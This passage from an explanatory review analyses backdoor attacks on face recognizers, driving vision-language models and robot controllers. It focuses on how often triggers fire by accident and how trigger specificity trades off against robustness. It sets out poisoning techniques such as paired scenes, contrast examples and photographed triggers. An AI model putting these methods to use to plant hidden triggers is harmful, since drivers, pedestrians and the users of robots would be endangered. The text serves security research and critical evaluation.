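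The bias also made gradient matching, the more elaborate attack, easier. With 5% of the target's photos altered and the weaker pixel changes, of about 8 steps on the 255-step scale, it succeeded 97% of the time for the biased pair and between 0% and 23% of the time for the other four. Those four needed the stronger changes to reach rates between 85% and 98%. Dao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles something the target already wears.

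That choice probably makes the backdoor harder to restrict to Bob. The model learns from the target's eyeglasses to connect dark eyewear with the target, regardless of Bob's face, so other people who put on sunglasses may also be recognized as the target. The five pairs don't show how many would, because each target is paired with only one source person. An attacker could test this by training a clean model and running it on photos of everyone else in the sunglasses.

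The same test would make the suspicion rate easier to interpret. The clean model's 26% error for one pair is almost twice the 13.9% suspicion rate for sunglasses. If the target in the sunglasses measurement also resembled the trigger, a clean model might make many of the same mistakes. If it resembled the other four, a clean model would probably make almost none of them, and nearly all of the 13.9% would come from the backdoor.

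The backdoor from the simple attack can also arise without an attacker. Alice might wear black eyeglasses in most of her staff photos and sunglasses in a few others, all correctly labeled with her name. The training set would then be much like the one that produced the 82% error rate, and the model could classify a colleague in sunglasses as Alice.

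## Tests on driving scenes and video that lack the trigger

Most images a camera takes contain neither the trigger nor anything chosen to resemble it. The face-recognition researchers measured little on such images beyond the model's overall accuracy. Researchers who plant backdoors in driving software have measured how often such images activate the backdoor, and most of the false-trigger rates they report are below 4%. Those rates are hard to interpret because some of the test images may contain the trigger after all, and because a car takes thousands of images an hour.

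### Five objects on ordinary streets

Ni and colleagues attacked vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They told the model that it was driving a car and asked for the safe action. The attacker wanted it to recommend sudden braking or acceleration whenever a trigger object was in view.

The researchers took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They used an image-editing program to add the trigger object to each image and a language model to rewrite the original driving advice so that it recommended the attacker's action. They paired each edited image with the unedited version and the answer the target model had given before the attack. The unedited images served as contrast examples that differed from the poisoned ones in little except the trigger.

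They did this for five objects, two actions and two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. For testing they set aside another 1,000 nuScenes images. With the trigger edited in, between 57% and 90% of these images produced the attacker's answer. The false-trigger rates on the unedited images were much lower:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
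|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Football | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Ni and colleagues highlight a red balloon trigger that caused sudden acceleration 92% of the time in 100 photos of people holding real balloons, with a false attack rate of 0.3% on the unedited street images. Their main results give a false attack rate of 1.1% for the same model, trigger and action, and they don't explain the difference.

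Small choices in training can change the rates that much. When the researchers used a different language model to rewrite the answers, the football rates fell from 1.1% to 0.4% for braking and from 0.5% to 0.1% for acceleration. The table therefore does not reliably show which of the five objects makes the most specific trigger.

### Real cones in the test images

Ni and colleagues do not say whether they checked the 1,000 unedited images for trigger objects. The *data card nuScenes* lists 97,959 labeled traffic cones, and the dataset's original paper, *nuScenes* (2019), reports about 40,000 labeled moments, an average of more than two cones per moment across the car's six cameras. Cones cluster around roadworks and the test used only the front camera, so many of the images probably show no cones, but some almost certainly do. If the attacker wants any cone to trigger the backdoor, an activation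 on a real cone is not a model error.

The highest rate in the table, 3.7%, belongs to a cone backdoor, which is what unnoticed cones would produce. But the MiniGPT-4 backdoor that links cones to acceleration fired on 66.8% of the edited images and on none of the unedited ones. Suppose that ten of the unedited images showed a cone as clearly as the edited images did. The chance that this backdoor would miss all ten is

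(1 − 0.668)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00002

So either the test set contained very few prominent cones, or this backdoor responds to edited cones but not to most real ones. Real cones are often small and far away, and the model may also have learned traces left by the editing program. The LLaVA-1.5 backdoors did work on photos of real cones, footballs and balloons at least 65% of the time, but the researchers did not run that test on MiniGPT-4.

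nuScenes labels cones, so the images with cones would have been easy to separate. It has no label for fire hydrants, so someone would have to look through the images to find them.

### What a clean model would have answered

The false-trigger rates also lack a comparison with a clean model. Ni and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models only on two general image question-answering tests, neither of which covers driving advice, and the scores were nearly identical. Sudden braking is sometimes the right advice on a busy street, so a clean model might recommend it too.

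For MiniGPT-4, the rate of accidental activation evidently depended much more on the requested action than on the trigger. Its braking rates lie between 2.3% and 3.5% for all five trigger objects, while its acceleration rates never exceed 0.3%. Since most of the images lack the trigger, this difference suggests that the model was already inclined to recommend braking. Training would have preserved that inclination, because the answers in the contrast examples came from the model before the attack.

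LLaVA-1.5 shows no such pattern; its rates average 1.6% for braking and 1.4% for acceleration. A clean model is unlikely to recommend sudden acceleration, so the acceleration rates are probably the better estimate of what the backdoor adds.

### Models that give the attacker's answer to everything

Ni and colleagues also trained models with parts of their method removed. In one variant, they replaced the rewritten advice with a fixed sentence that named the trigger and recommended the attacker's action. In another, they left out the unedited images. Each cell below gives LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate, then its false-trigger rate on unedited street images.

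| Trigger and action | Full method | Fixed sentence | No unedited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, brake | 70.5% / 1.1% | 95.0% / 64.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Football, accelerate | 65.2% / 0.5% | 97.3% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Balloon, brake | 80.4% / 0.3% | 96.2% / 34.9% | 98.4% / 96.3% |
| Balloon, accelerate | 83.3% / 0.3% | 96.1% / 37.6% | 99.9% / 99.9% |

The models in the last column have hardly learned a trigger, since they recommend the attacker's action with or without the object, even though they have the highest attack success. The first number minus the second measures how much the object changes the answer. For the football and acceleration, this difference is about 65 percentage points with the full method, 15 with the fixed sentence and 0 without unedited images.

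In the last column, every training example ends in the attacker's answer, so the model can reach a low loss without using the image. The face recognizers trained on too few eyeglass wearers learned an overly broad trigger for the same reason, but this model could ignore the trigger completely. The researchers also varied the weight of the poisoned examples in training. False-trigger rates stayed low at weights between one sixth and two thirds, and rose at five sixths or more.

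The fixed-sentence models did train on unedited images, so their accidental activations need another explanation. Ni and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to a simple, constant answer. Another possible contributor is that such models often write by choosing the likeliest next word. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer a 30% probability and ordinary advice 70%. If ordinary advice can begin in many ways, none of them above 10%, the opening of the fixed sentence is still the likeliest, so the model will start that sentence and then complete it. Rewritten answers vary as much as ordinary advice does, which removes this advantage. The researchers did not test this second explanation.

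An attacker would discard a model that recommends sudden acceleration in a third of ordinary street scenes, because any test drive would expose it. Low activation rates on trigger-free images are therefore partly a result of selection. Nothing in this experiment similarly selected against activation on lookalikes, such as a red ball in place of a red balloon, and the researchers did not test them separately.

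### Graffiti and a change of language

A trigger with two parts should appear by chance less often. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combining graffiti on a wall with a question translated into another language, such as Chinese. They trained driving models of two sizes, each with three amounts of poisoned data. The six models gave the attacker's answer on 0.00% to 0.56% of clean samples.

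Those samples leave out the most likely accident, in which a Chinese-speaking passenger asks a question in Chinese with no graffiti nearby. When Wang and colleagues used the change of language as the only trigger, attack success averaged 85% on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, so language is a strong signal by itself. They describe no contrast examples with only half of the trigger, so their combined backdoor might fire on many Chinese questions without any graffiti.

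Graffiti was a much weaker trigger. With the least poisoned data, the larger model learned the attacker's answer but did not link it to graffiti. It gave that answer on 5% of samples with graffiti and 6.15% of clean ones.

### Two objects in a particular position

*CIS-BA* uses a person's position under an umbrella as its trigger. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and the backdoor activates when the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box and the sides of the person's box lie between the umbrella's left and right edges. One version of the backdoor then labels the person a stop sign, and another removes the person from the results.

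To measure false triggering, the researchers filmed three videos in which the umbrella moved in and out of position. They counted activations in the 3,199 frames that did not satisfy the rule. The average false-trigger rate across the videos ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%, depending on the detector and the version of the attack.

The 3.92% is the average of 0.78%, 0.00% and 10.99%. In the third video, the errors occurred when an edge of the person's box nearly lined up with the limit. There, a tiny movement of the umbrella changes the correct answer under the rule but hardly changes the picture, so a detector that learned the rule from examples will make mistakes on both sides of the limit. That video also had the lowest attack success rates of the three.

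The evidence is limited to 53 seconds of video (3,199 frames at 60 frames a second). The 10.99% corresponds to about 90 frames, or a second and a half, and could come from a single moment when the umbrella was near the limit.

*CIS-BA* gives no rate for a clean detector on these frames. This omission matters little for the stop-sign version, because a clean detector would rarely mistake a person for a stop sign. It matters more for the disappearance version, because an umbrella can partly hide a person and cause any detector to miss them.

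People who meet the rule by accident are a bigger problem for this attacker. In the same videos, the backdoor fired on an average of 95% to 98% of the frames that met the rule, and anyone walking under an umbrella in the rain may meet it.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trigger, which requires two objects to overlap in the camera's view. In one demonstration, a detector labels a person as a pizza when the person and a car overlap enough. The supplement lists attack success rates from 78.5% to 98.0% for four detectors, whose overall accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the clean versions. Unlike the umbrella test, it lists no false-trigger rate for near misses, such as people who stand near a car without overlapping it enough. Pedestrians overlap with cars in many street scenes, so this trigger would often appear without an attacker.

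### Riders who vanish from a forecast

For some backdoors, a test on empty roads cannot reveal a false activation. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video so that another program can plan the car's path. When a delivery rider in yellow approaches, the backdoored model predicts a road without the rider. That prediction is correct if there was no rider, so a useful test checks whether the model also leaves other road users out of its predictions.

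The researchers edited three kinds of road user into driving scenes. They counted how often the model erased the road user and the planning program drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. This happened in 86.2% of scenes with the yellow rider, 24.6% with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

Shuai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not respond to riders or yellow objects in general, but these rates are high for lookalikes that share only one feature with the trigger.

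Unlike most researchers in this area, they also tested a clean model, which made the same double error in 12.5% of scenes with the yellow rider. They give no clean-model rates for the blue rider or the bicycle. If those rates were also 12.5%, the backdoor would account for about 12 of the 24.6 percentage points for the blue rider and 19 of the 31.4 for the bicycle.

### From images to hours of driving

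A rate per image gives little sense of how often something would go wrong on the road. If a car analyzes two images a second, it analyzes 7,200 an hour, and the number of images that activate the backdoor is

7,200 × 0.003 ≈ 22 per hour at a rate of 0.3%

7,200 × 0.037 ≈ 266 per hour at a rate of 3.7%

Consecutive images are nearly identical, so the 22 activations may not be scattered over the hour as they would be if the images were independent. *FrustumFormer* (2023) describes nuScenes recordings as about 20 seconds long, with labels for two moments a second, so a car that waits at a red light throughout a recording would contribute 40 almost identical images. If activations came in runs of ten, 22 activated images would make up about two episodes an hour, each lasting five seconds.

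Errors that take up 0.3% of an hour total about 11 seconds whether they are scattered or come in sustained runs, but the runs are more dangerous. A car could ignore advice to accelerate unless the model repeated it for a second or two, which would filter out most scattered errors but not a five-second run. The household-robot study avoids part of this problem by counting whole tasks.

The hourly figures are only conversions of the test results and may not match ordinary driving, because nuScenes is not a random sample. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes its 1,000 scenes as carefully selected, and an ordinary hour of driving is probably less eventful. Ni and colleagues do not specify whether their training and test images came from different recordings. If some came from the same recordings, the test included near copies of images that the model had already learned to treat as harmless,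 and the rate on unfamiliar streets could be higher.

### When the backdoor never fires in a test

Several of these tests found no activations, which does not mean that the true rate is zero. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% upper limit, the rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. For *n* independent images and a true rate *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives

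*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no activations in 100 images, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. With none in 1,000, it could be 0.3%.

Three of the MiniGPT-4 backdoors scored 0.0% on 1,000 images, which is compatible with up to 22 activated images an hour. Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% but do not state how many clean samples they used. Most of their percentages match whole numbers of activations out of 180 to 195 samples. If they used 190, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 1.6%, or roughly 115 activated images an hour. The 0.3% balloon figure is also uncertain, because it is based on three activations in 1,000 images, which are compatible with true rates from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

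All of these limits assume independent images. If 1,000 test images consisted of 25 complete nuScenes recordings, they could provide little more evidence than 25 independent trials, and the upper limit after no activations would be about 11%. A researcher would need about 21,600 independent images with no activations to show with 95% confidence that a backdoor activates on less than one image an hour when processing two images a second. That is more than 20 times as many images as Ni and colleagues used.

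## Paired scenes with and without the trigger object

Streets with traffic cones usually differ from other streets in more than the cones. They have roadworks, narrow lanes and slow cars, any of which might make a model recommend braking. To find out whether the cone itself matters, a researcher can use paired scenes, which show the same place twice with everything identical except for one object. The object's effect is then

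P(backdoor fires | scene with the object) − P(backdoor fires | same scene without it)

and the second term is a false-trigger rate on trigger-free images.

Researchers can use paired scenes for training as well as testing, as Ni and colleagues did with edited street photos. In a simulated home, a researcher can delete the trigger object and re-render the room, which leaves no editing traces.

### A knife and a vase in simulated homes

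Zhan and colleagues used simulated pairs to train household robots controlled by vision-language models. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a record of earlier actions and the current camera image, and chooses the next action. The trigger was a kitchen knife in one simulator and a vase in the other. The attacker wanted the robot to put the knife on the sofa or drop the vase on the floor.

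The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of normal tasks and tasks in which the robot saw the trigger object and carried out the attacker's plan. They then trained two open models, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, on pairs of scenes that had the same history of actions, one with the object and one without. The models learned to prefer the attacker's action when the object was present and the normal next action when it was missing. GPT-4o did not get this second stage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support it for images.

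| Model and trigger | False triggering, ordinary fine-tuning | False triggering, after paired scenes | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, after paired scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% | 0% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% | 0% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% | 0% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o, knife | 10.0% | – | 32.4% | – |
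| GPT-4o, vase | 19.5% | – | 55.8% | – |

A run counted as a false trigger if the robot never saw the object but the model's written reasoning treated it as present. GPT-4o initially did not learn the backdoor at all, so the researchers trained it further on a different mix of examples. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other models.

The rates after ordinary fine-tuning look much worse than those of the driving models, which never exceeded 3.7% with the full method. Much of the gap comes from counting whole runs. The normal training runs in the knife simulator averaged about 23 steps. If test runs were equally long and each image had the same independent chance of activating the backdoor, a rate of 50% per run would correspond to

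1 − 0.5^(1/23) ≈ 3% per image

which is within the range of the driving models. The same calculation for InternVL3 and the vase, where runs averaged 9.5 steps, gives about 16% per image, so that backdoor really was much broader.

The false triggers also interfered with the robots' normal tasks. InternVL3 completed 19% of the normal tasks in the knife simulator after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, 11% after the attacker's ordinary fine-tuning, and 23% after the paired stage.

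### Why the pairs narrow the trigger

In the knife simulator, the attack examples came from only six scenes and the normal examples from 11. A model could therefore keep its training loss fairly low by linking the attacker's action to particular rooms, or to whatever else those rooms had in common. In the paired data, each room appears once with each answer, so

P(attacker's action is correct | room and earlier actions) = 1/2

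When the same room appears with and without the trigger object, the model can't use the room to choose between labels and has to use the object. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labeled photos of other bandanas to their training data, but these probably gave weaker guidance because separately taken photos also differ in pose and light.

The experiment does not separate the effect of pairing from that of extra training. The second stage gave the models more training and a new objective along with the pairs, and Zhan and colleagues report no version of it with unpaired scenes. In the knife pairs, removing the knife also removed a visual label, because that simulator draws a labeled box around each relevant object in the camera image. The researchers acknowledge that the boxes make the trigger easier to detect. However, the boxes can't explain the whole improvement, since false triggering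 also fell to 0% in the vase simulator, which had no boxes.

### Specificity and reliability can improve together

Once a model has finished training, its backdoor can generally be made more specific only by making it less reliable. Suppose the model gives the attacker's action a 40% probability in some kitchens without a knife and 60% in some kitchens with one. If the attacker could require a 70% probability before the backdoor fires, it would not fire in any of these kitchens. Further training, however, can lower the first probability and raise the second, making both false activations and missed activations rarer.

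In the four cases where Zhan and colleagues used the paired training stage, attack success rose by 12 to 30 percentage points and false triggering fell to zero. They also varied the amount of attack data for Qwen2-VL with the knife as the trigger. Paired training improved both attack success and normal task performance at all six amounts, and it raised attack success more than fivefold at the smallest amount.

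The backdoor still missed many vases. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of activations that were correct, with recall, the share of trigger appearances that activated the backdoor:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After paired training, Qwen2-VL scored 0.721 with the vase as the trigger, and InternVL3 scored 0.951 with the knife. If every activation was correct, these scores correspond to recall of about 56% and 91%, respectively. The researchers found that the models had trouble detecting small or partly hidden vases. Paired training reduced both false activations and misses, but it did not eliminate misses.

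To test the knife backdoor in unfamiliar places, the researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways. The backdoor fired 92.3% of the time, so the models had not simply learned that knives belong in kitchens. The test covered five scenes and 27 tasks, but 92.3% matches 24 of 26 tasks rather than 25 of 27, which would be 92.6%. A result of 24 of 26 is compatible with true rates from about 75% to 99%. The researchers do not report how often the backdoor fired in the same places without a knife, so it is unclear whether it stays inactive as reliably in a garden as in a living room.

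### Limits of the 0% result

The false-trigger tests used rooms without the trigger object, and the researchers did not separately test lookalikes such as scissors or a metal ruler. The paired stage doesn't rule out activation on lookalikes either, because a model whose backdoor activates on any long metal object makes no mistakes on a pair in which one kitchen has a knife and the other has nothing in its place.

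The triggers were also broad by design. The study's project page, *Visual Backdoor Attacks on MLLM Embodied Decision Making via Contrastive Trigger Learning* (2025), shows four different knives, two yellow vases and two blue ones. In the vase simulator, the backdoor fired in scenes with several different-looking vases. Almost every home has a kitchen knife, so the knife backdoor would often fire by accident even if it never fired in a room without one.

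With 100 trigger-free scenarios per simulator, every false-trigger rate should be a whole percentage. The knife rates are, but the vase rates of 22.5%, 81.3% and 19.5% are not, and no single number of runs up to 100 produces all three. The researchers may have excluded runs in which the robot happened to see a vase, with the number of exclusions differing between models. Fewer runs would make the reported zeros weaker evidence of a low false-trigger rate. If only 40 runs counted, the smallest number that gives 22.5%, a reported zero would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 7% instead of 3%.

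An earlier text experiment suggests that close lookalikes would have raised the rate. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) planted backdoors in language models that chose driving actions from written descriptions of a scene. One trigger was a gray trash bin ahead of the car. The training data included contrast examples, which changed a detail of the trigger scene and kept the normal answer. The models still gave the attacker's answer on 2% to 42% of such altered scenes, even though they didn't have to recognize objects in an image.

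These results also show no fixed trade-off between attack success and false triggers. In a highway simulator, GPT-3.5 had a higher attack success rate than Llama 2 (95.1% against 74.2%) and a lower false-trigger rate (13.1% against 22.6%). PaLM 2 fits the expected pattern better. On the highway, the attack succeeded every time and fired on 42% of near misses, while on nuScenes scenes it succeeded 36% of the time and fired on 2% of near misses. All the nuScenes rates for this attack are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests 50 test scenes, so the 2% may be a single activation.

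### A red mug among similar objects

Robotics researchers have since tested images containing objects that resemble the trigger. *BadVLA* (2025), which used a red mug as one of its triggers, warned that everyday objects could act as triggers without anyone realizing it. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used a red mug and measured how a backdoored robot arm behaved around objects that shared the mug's color or shape.

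The backdoor was meant to make the arm fail at its task whenever the red mug was in view, so a low success rate probably means the backdoor is firing. The researchers placed the objects in a simulated workspace and turned the mugs to different angles, upright and upside down. The ranges below cover the conditions they tested on one model, OpenVLA-OFT.

| Objects added to the scene | Task success |
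|---|---|
| Red mug (the trigger) | 0–1.85% |
| Orange mug | 64.85–82.85% |
| Purple mug | 80.55–93.50% |
| Yellow mug | 92.15–98.15% |
| Green, blue or cyan mug | 94.45–99.10% |
| Red object of another shape | 81.25–100% |
| Blue mug and a separate red object | 94.44–95.37% |

In the last row, a blue mug beside a red box or capsule rarely caused a failure. The backdoor apparently needs redness and a mug shape in the same object, not just in the same image.

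Zhao and colleagues also ran the original model on the same scenes. Across 13,680 runs with lookalikes and other distracting objects, task success fell from 97.87% before the attack to 92.73% after it. The backdoor therefore lowered success by about 5 percentage points on this set.

Orange mugs had the worst results, which that average does not show. If the original model handled orange mugs as well as the distracting objects overall, the backdoor reduced success with them by 15 to 33 points. The researchers suggest that orange is close enough to red to activate the backdoor unintentionally. They had used orange mugs as contrast examples when they built the attack, but this only narrowed the trigger and did not fully separate orange from red. Purple and cyan mugs appeared only in the test. Cyan caused almost no drop in success, but purple had the worst results after orange.

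The comparison with the original model mattered even more on a set of long tasks. Before the attack, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 95% of the time in clean scenes but only 77% once the researchers added distracting objects. After the attack, its success rate with those objects was 71%. Of the 24-point drop from 95% to 71%, the objects account for 18 points and the backdoor for 6. That was the largest loss from the backdoor across two robot models and four sets of tasks, and on one set the attacked model did slightly better than the original.

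When the researchers put too much weight on preventing the backdoor from responding to anything except the red mug, its response to the mug also weakened. But the gap between its responses to the mug and to everything else widened as they allowed more changes to the model, so the trade-off between specificity and strength depended on how much the attacker could alter.

### The same cup in another position

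A lookalike can be the trigger object itself in a different state. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an upside-down cup as the trigger for a simulated robot arm. On the tasks chosen for this test, the arm failed every time when the cup was upside down and about 10% of the time when it was upright or lying on its side.

The study counts all of these failures as attack successes, but the model failed on 4.2% of the same tasks before the attack, with no cup added. The backdoor may therefore account for only about 6 of the 10 percentage points, and perhaps less, since an extra cup could also distract an unattacked model. The red-mug backdoor, by contrast, worked whether the mug was upright or inverted.

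### Near misses that a robot feels

In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) tested near misses for a backdoor trigger that can be detected without a camera. The backdoor was meant to make a simulated four-legged robot head for an object representing a person after it walked over a patch of small stones or spikes. Walls, collisions and sudden stops can produce similar foot-pressure readings, so the researchers included such events in training with normal answers.

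In a test on recorded situations, the backdoor fired in 61 of 80 cases with the patch, 6 of 80 near misses and 1 of 80 cases of normal walking. The higher rate for near misses than for normal walking is unsurprising, but the difference could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack would work more often in a complete run than in a single recorded situation, because the robot gets several chances to react as it crosses the patch. The same reasoning applies to accidental activation. If a robot bumped into things ten times and each bump had an independent 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation would be about 54%.

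## Measurements of how far a trigger can vary before it fails

The red-mug backdoor worked whether the mug was upright or upside down, but it also seems to have fired on some orange mugs. A physical object's appearance in photos varies with angle, light and distance, so a reliable backdoor has to accept a range of appearances. The wider that range, the more benign objects are likely to fall within it. Most researchers who have measured the range wanted to know how reliable an attack is, but their results also bear on how often it would fire by accident.

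### A region around the trigger

Every possible photo can be treated as a point on a map, with similar photos close together. After training, the model labels every photo in some region of the map "Alice". The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's bandana photos that fall in this region. Any benign photo that falls in it is an accidental activation.

If the region were a circle, an attacker who doubled its radius would cover more of the cloud but also quadruple the area. Real photos vary in far more than two ways, and in ten dimensions the same doubling would multiply the volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

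Robustness and specificity conflict only when the region grows toward benign objects. If it grows only toward dimmer light, for example, it takes in dim photos of the bandana without getting closer to headscarves.

Even a backdoor trained on one unchanging pattern can be activated by variations of that pattern. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which tries to reconstruct triggers from backdoored models, found that planting one trigger also plants a range of others with different sizes and textures. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a trigger shown at 70% of its training intensity worked 91.62% of the time, compared with 99.65% at full intensity.

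### Patterns that move or change size

A backdoor trained on a fixed pattern may tolerate too little variation in the trigger to work in front of a camera. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that most attacks at the time kept the trigger's appearance and position the same in training and testing, and showed that such attacks become unreliable when the trigger's appearance or position changes at test time.

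In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector with a small square trigger in the top left corner of the image, then tried the trigger in 144 places across the whole image. Average attack success was only about 4%, whether the trigger was 10 or 40 pixels wide.

They also trained a detector on a pattern 50 pixels wide, then resized the pattern without moving its corner. In the version where the pattern replaced the pixels beneath it, attack success was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. Because an object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, the latter two sizes correspond to half and five times the original distance.

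A backdoor this narrow would rarely activate by accident, but it is also of little use to an attacker who can't control where the object appears in the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a mug, which they showed to the model from many angles and in many sizes and positions. They measured accuracy on clean images, attack success, and average attack success across positions, none of which shows how often other people's mugs activate the backdoor.

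### Pasted pictures and photographs

A pasted picture of a real object has the same weakness as a fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of mislabeled training images, one with a digital picture of the trigger pasted in and the other made up of photographs of the real object. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned images. The table shows each attack's success rate when tested on photographs of the real object.

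| Trigger | Pasted, whole network retrained | Photographed, whole network retrained | Pasted, last layer retrained | Photographed, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100% | 85.7% | 99.7% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 35.0% | 77.9% |

Dao and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between memorizing and generalizing. The pasted picture is the same in every poisoned image, so the model can memorize it. Photographs differ in light, size and position, so the model has to learn what they have in common.

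The last two columns fit this explanation. When only the last layer is retrained, the model has to use features it learned from a large image collection, and these probably respond similarly to a picture of sunglasses and to real ones. Retraining the whole network lets it learn features that respond only to the pasted picture.

The test again included the photos used for poisoning, but this makes little difference. If the researchers divided their 1,406 cat photos evenly among three objects, removing 30 successful phone photos would lower the success rate from 56.4% to about 53%.

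Owners also photograph their cats beside phones. If an attacker used photographs, the chance that such a picture would accidentally activate the backdoor would rise from about 1% to more than 50%.

### A printed pattern and a real basketball

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of angle and distance separately. Their backdoor makes an object detector either report large numbers of nonexistent objects or miss the real ones. They tried four fixed patterns as triggers, including a chessboard and a picture of a basketball. They filmed 100 frames in each of five angle ranges, spanning 15° to 165°, and each of five distance ranges, spanning 1 to 5 meters.

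Each of the four fixed patterns worked on at least 88% of frames in the middle range of angles, but on only 5% to 17% at the two ends. Their average success rates ranged from 27% to 52% across angles and from 27% to 38% across distances, and none worked in the farthest distance range.

The researchers then trained a detector on varied basketballs that an image-editing model had drawn into the scenes, and tested it with a real ball. The attack's success rate averaged 76% across angles and 75% across distances. It fell to 58% to 60% of frames at the ends of the angle range and to about 40% in the farthest distance range.

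Some of this improvement may come from the ball's shape. A flat print seen at 15° looks about a quarter of its full width (sin 15° ≈ 0.26), while a ball looks equally wide from every side. A fairer comparison would have tested the real ball on a detector trained with the fixed basketball picture.

Zhang and colleagues did not test other balls or round orange objects, so their experiment shows how much the varied training improved reliability but not how much it reduced specificity. A backdoor that recognizes real basketballs from more angles will also activate on more benign images of basketballs, such as photos of children playing with them.

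### Wide in some directions, narrow in others

*FlowHijack* used an upside-down cup as a trigger and found that the backdoor tolerated more variation in the cup's size and position than in its orientation. The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time when the researchers halved the cup's size, doubled its width and height (which quadruples the number of pixels it covers), or moved it to either of two other places. Success fell to 21% when the cup was 1% of its original size. The backdoor rarely fired when the cup was upright.

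The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA* can still work when the objects' appearance changes a lot, because it depends only on their relative position. Attack success stayed near 100% in four videos with varied light, angles and distances, and fell by about 5% in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances.

Zhan and colleagues similarly found that their vase trigger could set off the robot's backdoor even when only part of a vase was visible. This makes the attack more reliable in a cluttered room, but it also gives the model less information to distinguish a vase from a jug.

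### The exclusivity measure

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, proposed a single number for how narrow a trigger region is, which they call exclusivity. A program searches for the largest change to the trigger's pixels that still lets the backdoor fire. The score is then

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min)·√N)

Here ‖δ_max‖ is the size of the largest tolerated change, and ‖δ_b‖ is the size of the largest change the pixel range allows. The lowest and highest permitted pixel values are t_min and t_max, and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The largest allowed change moves every pixel to the farther end of its range, so a pixel with a value of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves by 0.8.

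Exclusivity ranges from 0% for a backdoor that tolerates the largest possible change to 100% for one that fires only on the exact trigger. The paper's abstract defines exclusivity as the ability to keep working when the input varies, but that is robustness, the opposite of what the formula measures.

Suppose that a backdoor tolerates 0.9 of the maximum change, the pixel range is 1 and the trigger has 36 pixels. Its exclusivity is

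1 − 0.9^√36 = 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

With 144 pixels and the same relative tolerance, it is

1 − 0.9^√144 = 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

The larger trigger scores higher because of the exponent, which is a compromise between comparing radii (an exponent of 1) and comparing the volumes of balls with those radii (an exponent of N). For 36 pixels, the smaller ball would have only 0.9³⁶, or about 2%, of the larger one's volume.

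Qiu and colleagues tested a standard backdoor with a 6-by-6-pixel patch. It scored 0% on a dataset of everyday objects and on one of traffic signs, and 34% on a third dataset with 200 classes. They also built two narrower versions, which scored 85% and 87% on everyday objects, 84% and 89% on traffic signs, and 67% and 72% on the third dataset. Both narrower versions had an attack success rate of at least 99.98% on all three datasets and were harder for existing detectors to find.

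The scores exaggerate the narrowing. On the everyday objects, the largest tolerated change fell from 7.76 for the standard backdoor to 6.68 and 6.36 for the narrower ones, reductions of 14% and 18%. Because of the exponent in the score, these reductions raised it from 0% to more than 80%.

The score also depends on how well the search works. If it misses the largest tolerated change, the backdoor looks narrower than it is. A simpler version of the search found a tolerated change of only 5.13 for the standard backdoor. If 7.76 is the maximum possible, as the score of 0% implies, the formula for 36 pixels would have given

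1 − (5.13 / 7.76)⁶ ≈ 0.92

so the weaker search would have made the broadest of the three backdoors look very narrow.

Narrowing the trigger did not make it fragile to random noise. When the researchers added noise to the images, the accuracy of one model with a narrower backdoor fell from 95% to 70%, while the attack's success rate fell only from nearly 100% to 91%.

### Why pixel distance misjudges a bandana

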